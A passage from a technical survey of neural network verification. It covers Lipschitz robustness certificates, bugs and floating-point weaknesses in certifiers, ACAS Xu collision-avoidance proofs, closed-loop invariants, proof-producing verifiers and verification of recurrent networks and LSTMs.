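The gap between the product and the true constant directly affects the results. A search for steep places in trained GloRo Nets found slopes of 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the slope found on CIFAR-10 were the true constant, the share of images both classified correctly and certified would rise from 58% to 64% without any change to the weights. An overestimate also hurts training, because it forces the network to keep its scores flatter than robustness requires, which makes it harder to separate similar images of different classes.

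### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given ε. In 2021, GloRo Nets reached 95.7% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 62.8% at ε = 1.58. On CIFAR-10 they reached 58.4% at ε = 36/255, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee. Randomized smoothing reached 64.2%, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. It also took more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while a GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds.

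Most later networks keep the norm of every layer at 1 or below, usually with orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Developers can penalize weights that deviate from orthogonality, use a formula that turns any matrix of free parameters into a suitable one, or change the training algorithm so that each step keeps the weight matrix orthogonal. The penalty only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so a layer's norm can still exceed 1.

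*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the training algorithm and replaces convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring parts of an image, with a shift of some features by one position, which preserves length exactly. The table compares LipNeXt's certified accuracy with that of GloRo Nets and of BRONet, the strongest earlier network at ε = 36/255. The last column gives LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy, which does not require a certificate.

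| Dataset | ε (Euclidean) | GloRo Nets (2021) | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) | LipNeXt, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 58.4% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | – | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | – | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 22.4% | 29.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | – | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
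| ImageNet | 1 | – | – | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have 2 billion parameters, more than 14 times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the verification competitions. No method in the previous section handles networks close to this size. But size alone makes little difference at the smaller radius, 36/255. BRONet came within half a percentage point of LipNeXt there with 86 million parameters, although it used extra training images from a generative model. Both networks also used such images for the CIFAR results. A larger radius also lowers ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for ε = 1, and it classified 41.0% of the images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the network trained for 36/255.

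### Errors in the certifier

The certificate is only as good as the computed K. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the original GloRo code certify answers that aren't robust:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small constant to the length of a vector. For layers with small weights, this made the norm too low.
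- If all classes had the same score, the code certified the answer for every ε, although such an input lies exactly on a class boundary.
- With extremely small weights, rounding reduced K to 0, so every answer passed.

They exploited the first error by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

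A fourth problem is that the GloRo code computes norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them. Power iteration starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM (where M is the weight matrix and Mᵀ its transpose), and measures how much M stretches the result. The norm is the largest stretch of any vector, so the stretch of one vector can't exceed it. The estimate therefore approaches the norm from below, and if the iteration stops early, K is too small and the test is too lenient.

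Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, had introduced. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm we want. Replacing M by MᵀM squares the norm, so after n replacements one takes n square roots of the Frobenius norm. The result is an upper bound at every step. For a matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, the true norm is 2:

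| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration happened to start from (0, 1), it would return 1 however long it ran.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a specification. The proof covers both the computation of K and the test itself, and the program calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding. It gives up almost no certified accuracy compared with the GloRo code on the same networks:

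| Network | ε | Time to compute K | Certified accuracy | Change from GloRo code (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | −0.01 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | about 20 minutes | 79.54% | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | −0.22 |

The method computes K once per network, and each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that it only works on fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which is why the CIFAR-10 figure is so far below LipNeXt's 81.7% at practically the same ε.

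The Dafny proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, but real networks use floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, built an MNIST network with huge biases that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in practice. The verified certifier accepted 9,549 test images as robust at ε = 0.3, but for 24 of them a search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same search found no failures on the three normally trained networks. Murray's new certifier subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin. It also computes the norms for the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

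### Answers at run time

The test runs on every input the system receives, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a random sample or on stable conditions. An attacker gains little by starting from a strange image, because the network withholds its answer if a change within ε could flip it. The attacker can still cause harm by making the network withhold answers. If a developer can't retrain an existing network, its K is usually too large to be useful.

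On the CIFAR-10 network from the last table, the test withholds an answer for 54% of the test images. Murray's attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the test images aren't robust at this ε. Another 20.5% are undecided, and a tighter K might certify some of them.

The guarantee also covers only changes within a small Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so brightening the whole image by one step of 1/255 moves it a distance of √3072/255, or about 55/255, which exceeds the usual radius of 36/255 even though nobody would notice the difference. Changing one pixel from pure red to pure green, much like the attack on the traffic light in the first section, moves the image by √2, or about 361/255. A larger ε would cover these changes, but certified accuracy falls quickly as ε grows, as the table for LipNeXt shows.

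As with any robustness proof, a certified answer can be wrong. The Dafny-verified certifier approved 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified. So about 22% of the certified answers were wrong, even though the certifier had worked as specified.

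## From a verified network to a safe system

A system can be unsafe even if its network is robust and accurate. The developer may prove a different rule from the one safety requires (the specification gap). The network can obey every rule about single outputs and still cause an accident through a series of them (the closed-loop gap). The program in the aircraft or car may also compute a different function from the network that the verifier examined (the implementation gap).

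### Rules for an aircraft and rules for a picture

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid an intruder. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network to use. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the classifiers discussed so far choose the class with the highest.

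Because every input is a physical quantity, engineers can state rules over whole regions. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties with Reluplex in 2017. Here are three of them, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

| Property | Inputs | Requirement | Share of the domain | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145, intruder's speed ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 0.02% | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, 4 timeouts |
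| 3 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800, direction −0.06 to 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | 0.0000025% | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 7 | All inputs | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | 100% | Timeout on the one network tested |

Property 1 describes a distant, slow intruder. It covers 7.9% of the distances and 5% of each range of speeds, which multiply to 0.02% of the domain. On MNIST, 10,000 neighbourhoods cover far less, one part in 10^544. Property 7 applies to the network for a large vertical separation, where a strong turn should be unnecessary.

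Property 3 covers only one part in 40 million of the input space, but it describes an intruder straight ahead and approaching fast, so volume is a poor measure of importance. A proof of the property shows that the network orders a turn, but not that the turn comes early enough. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

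A rule can also be too strict. Property 2 covers the same inputs as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. But a counterexample to property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which they expected retraining to fix. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a rule, so a person has to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong.

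For images, even writing the specification is difficult, because a single pixel value has no meaning comparable to a distance of 1,500 feet, and defining which pictures show a stop sign is as hard as defining which show a dog. Image verification uses robustness as a substitute for correctness because specifying robustness requires only one labelled picture and a distance ε. Some researchers hope to write specifications in terms of concepts that a network has learned, such as a sign's shape, rather than pixels.

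### From a written rule to a query

Even a rule that engineers can state precisely must be translated into queries that a verifier can handle. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and at least 0.7 radians to the left or right. A basic verifier accepts one box of inputs and one list of linear conditions at a time. Left and right require separate boxes, and in each box the network could choose any of four other advisories instead of "clear of conflict". The rule therefore becomes eight queries, and a developer who omits one proves a weaker property than intended.

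Specification languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle automate this step. A developer writes the rule once, in readable form, and the language's compiler turns it into queries for existing verifiers. Vehicle also connects the result to Agda, a tool for writing machine-checked proofs, so that a fact about the network can be used in a proof about a larger program. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that Vehicle accepts only linear properties, which rules out many requirements for physical systems. The compiler also cannot check whether the developer chose the right rule. And because the proof relies on the verifier's result, a bug in the verifier can undermine the whole proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) therefore argues that these languages need verifiers whose results others can check.

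### Collisions over many steps

Neither the ten properties nor TwoSafe's global robustness proofs for ACAS Xu cover collisions. In flight, the system issues an advisory every second, and each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. Verifying this loop requires a model of the aircraft as well as the network.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the loop under favourable assumptions: the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft receiving the advisories follows them exactly and at once. Any collision found under these assumptions is more serious as a result, though a proof of safety would be less reassuring.

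Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network sees them. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the analysis can simply run it on them instead of reasoning about its layers. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude into groups. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
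2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that set, and discard those for which the advisory would have been different.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the group is unreachable. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

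The search found such paths within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding, the original networks also steered the aircraft into near collisions. In one case, a fast intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned the aircraft back into that path.

Another case shows how little robustness may help. The angle to an intruder directly behind the aircraft can be π or −π, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. In a 159-second encounter, the angle jumped from −π to π and the advisory changed from weak left to strong right, a few seconds before the near collision. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely root cause. A robustness proof for small ε would not cover the jump, because the two inputs are numerically far apart.

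Bak and Tran did prove safety when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to the system with rounding, so an operator would have to install the rounding step too. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that approach each other head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so a near collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

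They also simulated random encounters in two situations, running 100 batches of 1.5 million for each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the vertical separation shrank during the encounter, there were only about seven near collisions in all 150 million simulations, and none occurred with the aircraft's own speed above 343 feet per second. The backward search found one at 964 feet per second. Random simulation can estimate how often the system fails, but it missed ranges of speed in which failures exist.

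### Proofs without a time limit

Many closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of starting states and bound where the system can go in the next few seconds. The bounds become looser at every step, and the guarantee covers only the period calculated, whereas a car's cruise control should be safe for a trip of any length.

An invariant avoids the time limit. It is a set of states that the system starts in and never leaves, so if it contains no collision, none can ever happen. Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at v metres per second and can reduce that speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/10 metres to avoid a crash, so the invariant consists of all states with a gap larger than v²/10. At a closing speed of 20, the car needs 40 metres. If the gap is 70 metres, the car may coast for a second, because 50 metres will remain. At 55 metres it has to brake, because coasting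 for a second would leave only 35.

Rules of this kind form a control envelope, which lists the actions that are safe in each state. Engineers can prove an envelope safe for unlimited time without considering any network. Teuber and colleagues do this in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes described by differential equations. Their method then derives the requirement that the network choose an action the envelope allows in every state of the invariant. If it does, the next state is also in the invariant, so the system stays in the invariant however long it runs.

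The requirement concerns single outputs, so existing verifiers could check it if it were linear, but the term v²/10 is not. Teuber and colleagues approximate such formulas with linear pieces and pass the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier. When the verifier reports a counterexample, an exact solver can check the original formula in a small region around that point with only a few variables, because a ReLU network is linear there. In their aircraft example, naively expanding the requirement could produce 39 trillion queries, while their method produced 19,000.

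That example was a vertical system, which advises the pilot to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu orders turns. It has a separate network with 270 ReLUs for each previous advisory. Two of the eight networks were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. Since each advisory determines which network runs next, two safe networks don't make the whole system safe.

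Even the two positive results assume that the intruder flies level and that the encounter starts inside the invariant, and the analysis ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. Without level flight, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for those two networks too.

Someone also has to find the invariant and prove it. Language models can now do part of this work for controllers that are given as formulas. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed functions to prove stability or safety, sometimes together with a controller, and SMT solvers or Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, had to confirm every condition. In one example, the solvers proved three of four conditions but timed out on the last, which contained a cosine. A language model then wrote a proof of that condition in Lean, which the checker accepted on the third attempt.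 The system solved 81 of 105 problems, and SMT solvers alone could not have confirmed 22 of those solutions. With a neural network controller, the conditions would also include the network's layers, which would make them much larger than the conditions in these problems.

### The network that actually runs

All these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software or the number of inputs processed together.

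Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took an MNIST network that classified 98.11% of test images correctly and added a few units that compute a sum like the one above. If the result indicates a particular precision or order of additions, the units change the network's answers and its accuracy falls to 0.11%. They tried the order-dependent versions in eight environments, then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. In the table, ω is the value at which adding 1 no longer has any effect, which is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic.

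| Hidden sum | Result from left to right | Other possible result | Environments that triggered the attack | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 in 32-bit | 1 in 64-bit | Whichever precision the attacker chose | 10 of 10 |
| Four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 1 to 15 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 2/512 added 512 times, then ω − ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
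| 1 added 512 times, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last row shows why the verifiers fail. The exact sum is 512, and a careful verifier calculates an interval that contains 512 despite its own rounding errors. But if a computer starts with ω, rounding removes each added 1 and the result is 0, which lies outside that interval. A more precise verifier would not help, because it would still bound the exact sum rather than the number the computer produces.

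In one case, the same network on the same graphics processor had an accuracy of 0.11% when it classified one image at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten together. Accuracy measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the other.

However, someone had to build these failures deliberately, and the attack in the last row did not occur in any of the tested environments. Murray's search, described in the previous section, also found rounding failures only in a specially constructed network. The results matter most when a network comes from a supplier who might be malicious, or when a safety case relies on the proof being strictly true. For computers that always add in the same known order, Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order and precision and rounds outwards. If the order varies, the verifier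 has to consider the worst one, which they suspect is NP-hard to find.

More ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and verify the exported copy. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) list errors this can introduce, such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image or a missing preprocessing step. The verifier may then prove a true statement about the wrong function. TorchLean defines the network once, in Lean, and uses this definition both to run and to verify it. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors, so users still have to trust it.

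### Proofs that a small program can check

The verifier is another program that users have to trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is normally nothing to check when the verifier reports that none exists. This is worrying given the wrong results in the 2026 competition, and because a coding agent wrote Vibecheck, the second-place tool.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended the verifier Marabou to write a certificate for such results. The certificate lists the case splits and shows that the constraints in each final case contradict each other. For the first section's claim that y stays below 2.2 on the whole square, the final cases are h2 active and h2 inactive. In both, adding the equations for h1, h2 and y gives a formula for y that can't exceed 2.

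For each case, the certificate only needs to list a multiplier for each equation, meaning the number of times to add it, which is one for each equation here. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Finding the splits and multipliers can take hours, but the checker only has to multiply, add, compare, and confirm that the splits cover every case.

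Isac and colleagues tested this on 113 ACAS Xu queries for which Marabou had reported no counterexample. The certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases, and the checker rejected 77 of them, from 16 queries. An SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed each of the 77, so Marabou's verdicts were right even where its proofs were flawed. Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The full slowdown is greater, because the researchers had to switch off some of Marabou's faster techniques that could not yet produce proofs. Certificates grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units.

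The checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it could also contain bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's certificates. The checker is written in Imandra, a system that combines programming with proof. It uses exact arithmetic, and a machine-checked proof covers its core reasoning. But even a perfect checker confirms only a statement about the network computed with real numbers, so it would accept a correct certificate for any of the networks with hidden sums.

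*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce smaller certificates. Some verifiers replace a network with a smaller, abstract one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. For example, h2 always lies between 0.5 and 0.9 on the box around (0.9, 0.2), so we can remove this unit and let y be h1 plus any number in that range. Since h1 is at least 0.9, y is at least 1.4, so the answer is "high" throughout the box.

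Their certificate has two parts. One proves the property for the smaller network, which Marabou can already do. The other proves that the smaller network's outputs include every output of the original, which here means checking the range of h2. Because the parts are separate, developers could combine different verifiers with different ways of shrinking a network. Elboher and colleagues worked out the proof rules for one such method, which merges units with similar ranges. They had not yet implemented the scheme or measured how much smaller the certificates would be.

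## What recurrent networks require

The networks in the previous sections compute each answer from one input of fixed size. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, reads a sequence of any length, such as the words of an email or a stream of sensor readings. It carries information from one step to the next in a list of numbers called its state. At step t, it computes the new state s_t from the old state and the current input x_t, and then the output y_t from the new state:

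s_t = φ(W·s_(t−1) + U·x_t + b) and y_t = V·s_t + c.

W, U and V are weight matrices, b and c are biases, and φ is ReLU or an S-shaped function such as tanh. The weights are the same at every step. An input can influence every later output through W.

A sequence classifier is locally robust at a given sequence if its predicted class stays the same whenever each input in the sequence changes by at most ε. A specification can also cover sequences of every length, for example by requiring that an output never exceeds a limit.

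### One unit with a memory

For example, a single unit might compute its new state as ReLU(0.5·old state + input). Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its state starts at 0. The goal is to prove that the state never exceeds 2.

Unrolling turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward one with a copy of the network for each step, where each copy passes its state to the next. The largest possible state is 1 after one step, 1.5 after two, 1.75 after three and 2 − 0.5^(T−1) after T steps. A verifier for feed-forward networks can prove the claim for any chosen T, but a proof for 100 steps does not cover step 101.

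An invariant removes this limit, as it did for the closed-loop systems in the previous section. If the old state lies in [0, 2], the new state is at least 0 and at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2, so it also lies in [0, 2]. The initial state is in this interval, so the state never leaves it. To check this, a verifier needs only one query about a single step, with the old state as an ordinary input.

The interval has to be chosen well. For example, [0, 1.5] is not an invariant, because a state of 1.5 can be followed by 1.75. The wider interval [0, 3] is an invariant, but it proves only that the state never exceeds 3.

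The same reasoning works for pairs of runs. Suppose two input sequences differ by at most ε at every step. If the states of the two runs differ by d at one step, they differ by at most 0.5·d + ε at the next. A difference of at most 2ε therefore stays at most 2ε, however long the sequences are.

If the weight on the old state is 1.1 instead of 0.5, a constant input of 1 drives the state to about 16 after ten steps and 1,164 after 50, and it keeps growing. No bounded invariant exists, because an invariant must contain all these values. If two input sequences differ by ε at every step, their states can move apart at the same rate. Unrolling still gives correct bounds for any fixed length.

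With tanh, which keeps the state between −1 and 1, a weight above 1 can even be useful. For the unit tanh(3·old state + input), with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval [0.9, 1] is an invariant, because the next state is at least tanh(3·0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.99. By symmetry, so is [−1, −0.9]. The unit can therefore store a yes or a no indefinitely, as long as the inputs stay in that range.

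### Errors that feed back

The bounds for the first unit are exact because it never becomes inactive. A verifier's bounds usually contain some slack, and a recurrent network feeds this slack back into itself. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with almost the same hidden units as the two-input network from the first section. Its state z starts at 0 and follows the rule

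new z = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + old z).

For inputs between 0 and 1, the first inner unit is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent and allows their difference to reach 1, so its upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step, without limit. If the old state had a weight of 0.5, the bound would level off at 2, still above the true value of 0.

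Exact methods avoid this error, but unrolling makes them slow. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n units. With 64 memory units and 100 steps, that is 6,336 more units, and verification time can grow exponentially with network size. Real applications can involve hundreds of steps.

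Hosseini and colleagues measured the cost on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units that steers a simulated lunar lander. The query was whether the lander's tilt is below 18 degrees after a given number of steps. All three methods give exact answers:

| Steps | Unrolled network (2019 method) | Direct encoding (2023) | Direct encoding with bounds computed first (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 s | 6 s | 0.1 s |
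| 3 | 440 s | 29 s | 15 s |
| 5 | 8,295 s | 84 s | 56 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,784 s | 453 s |

The direct encoding puts the constraints for all steps into one mixed-integer program, as VHAGaR does for global robustness. The 2025 version first computes bounds that take little compute to find units that are stable at a given step, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. This makes it about four times as fast at ten steps, which is a short sequence. Hosseini and colleagues report a speedup of an order of magnitude for longer runs.

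### Gates that multiply

Many recurrent networks are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which have a more complicated memory. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each step, it calculates three gates from the current input and the old hidden state. The gates are the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps each of them between 0 and 1. The network also computes a candidate g, which lies between −1 and 1 because it comes from tanh. Then

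new c = f·(old c) + i·g and new h = o·tanh(new c),

where each entry is multiplied by the corresponding entry. A forget gate near 1 keeps a stored value, and one near 0 erases it.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies these products as the main obstacle to verification. An ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight, whereas both factors in these LSTM products are uncertain.

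Suppose f lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the old c between 1 and 2. Since (f − 0.4)·(c − 1) can't be negative, multiplying out gives the linear lower bound

f·c ≥ 0.4·c + f − 0.4.

The error is exactly (f − 0.4)·(c − 1), which can reach 0.2. At f = 0.6 and c = 2, for example, the product is 1.2 but the bound is 1.0. Doubling the width of both ranges can quadruple the error. The error becomes part of the next cell state, which the next forget gate multiplies again. Splitting the ranges reduces the error but never removes it, whereas a single split makes the bounds on a ReLU exact.

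Researchers have mostly worked on finding better linear bounds. POPQORN, from 2019, was the first tool to bound the nonlinear parts of a recurrent network by linear functions and trace those bounds back to the inputs. Cert-RNN tightened the bounds in 2021. Prover, from the same year, chooses them by optimisation. For a product such as σ(x)·tanh(y), it samples points on the curved surface and finds the plane below all of them with the smallest average gap. The plane may cut through the surface between the samples, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary. It finds the upper plane in the same way.

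Lin and colleagues' tool DeepPrism instead minimises the volume between the two planes. With enough sample points, this selects the same planes as Prover's criterion, because a plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre. The main difference is that DeepPrism also penalises steep planes. It can divide the rectangle into up to 16 parts and combine the planes found for each. Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier tools on image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis. Like its predecessors, DeepPrism proves local robustness around one sequence of known length.

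### Splitting at the right step

When linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can split units into cases, as in branch and bound. In a recurrent network, the choice of step matters because an early error passes through all the later steps. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from POPQORN's bounds. If the proof fails, they split one unit at one step, recompute the bounds for all later steps in both cases, and repeat within a fixed budget. A bad choice of unit can't make a proof wrong, but it wastes time, so they choose units using SHAP, an attribution method that scores how much each unit contributed to the answer.

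They took 50 sequences for each network and raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed. They then tried splitting at that ε. Some sequences never failed within the range of ε they tested. The table gives some of the results:

| Network | Units | Steps | Sequences on which they tried splitting | Proofs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, CIFAR-10 images read as sequences | 64 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
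| ReLU, CIFAR-10 images read as sequences | 64 | 32 | 50 | 12 |
| ReLU, pen strokes of digits | 64 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| ReLU, pen strokes of digits | 64 | 45 | 50 | 3 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 32 | 1 | 16 | 14 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 32 | 7 | 50 | 8 |

An additional proof may mean only that the certified ε rose by 0.001, for example from 0.020 to 0.021. The benefit also shrinks as sequences get longer, because the same number of splits removes a smaller part of the accumulated error. For LSTMs, the longest sequences had seven steps, and the best success rate in the table comes from single-step sequences, where the network doesn't use its memory.

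### Invariants instead of copies

Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling by searching for invariants automatically. They illustrate this with a unit that computes ReLU(old state + input), for inputs between −3 and 3. The goal is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The state can grow by 3 at every step, so no fixed bound on it holds forever. A bound that depends on time is enough, namely that the state is at most 3·(t − 1) before step t.

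To use this bound, they build a feed-forward network that takes the stored value and the time t as ordinary inputs. An existing verifier then has to show that the output can't reach 16 if the input is at most 3, t is at most 5 and the stored value is at most 3·(t − 1). This holds because the output is at most 3 + 12 = 15. A separate query confirms that the bound is an invariant. The stored value is 0 before the first step, and if it is at most 3·(t − 1) before step t, it is at most 3·t afterwards.

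The new network has one more unit than the original, however many steps the claim covers. Jacoby and colleagues wrote a program that generates candidate invariants from templates. If a candidate is not an invariant, or is too weak to prove the claim, the program adjusts it and tries again. On speaker-recognition networks, they found this method orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

The invariant bounds each stored value separately, so it doesn't capture how the values are related. The verifier may then find a counterexample that starts from a combination of stored values the network can never reach, which doesn't show whether the property holds. Jacoby and colleagues also built the method for plain recurrent networks and left LSTMs for future work.

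### Limits on sensitivity

The Lipschitz certificate can also be computed for recurrent networks. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, unroll the network and bound how much its last output can change. They represent each tanh only by the constraint that its slope lies between 0 and 1. The smallest bound that follows is the solution of a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers handle efficiently.

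The experiments used 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks, on sequences of 1 to 100 steps. The upper bound on sensitivity was less than 1% above the largest value that a targeted search found for one step, and about 30% above it for long sequences. Ten million random pairs of sequences gave much lower estimates than the targeted search, so random testing would have made the networks look more robust than they are. The bound also covers errors in the initial state, which matter for controllers that restart the network often.

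However, the bound can be loose when every input changes a little, because it is proportional to the Euclidean length of all the changes combined. For the unit with weight 0.5, the best such constant is about 1.15 for long sequences. If each of 100 inputs changes by ε, the combined change has length 10ε, so the certificate bounds the change in the state by 11.5ε. The invariant on pairs of runs bounded it by 2ε.

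Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained all their networks so that the matrix W, which acts on the old state, multiplies differences by at most some q below 1. The argument for pairs of runs then gives a bound for sequences of every length. If U doesn't enlarge differences, the two runs' states stay within ε/(1 − q) of each other, which is 2ε for q = 0.5 and 100ε for q = 0.99.

In such a network, the influence of an input on the state must fade over time. With q = 0.5, it falls below a millionth of its original size after 20 steps. A higher q allows a longer memory but weakens the guarantee. The tanh unit that stores a yes or no shows that robust memory is possible without this condition, but proving that the memory is robust requires an invariant for each stored value.

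### Learning an automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. A model checker can explore all these states and so prove claims about sequences of any length. Some researchers therefore build an automaton that imitates a recurrent network and check the automaton instead. *Model checking deep neural networks* lists three such studies from 2021 and 2022, one on LSTMs.

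A learning program runs the network on many sequences and builds an automaton that gives the same outputs. It must then check whether the two agree on all other sequences. No finite number of runs can establish this, so the program usually compares them on random sequences.

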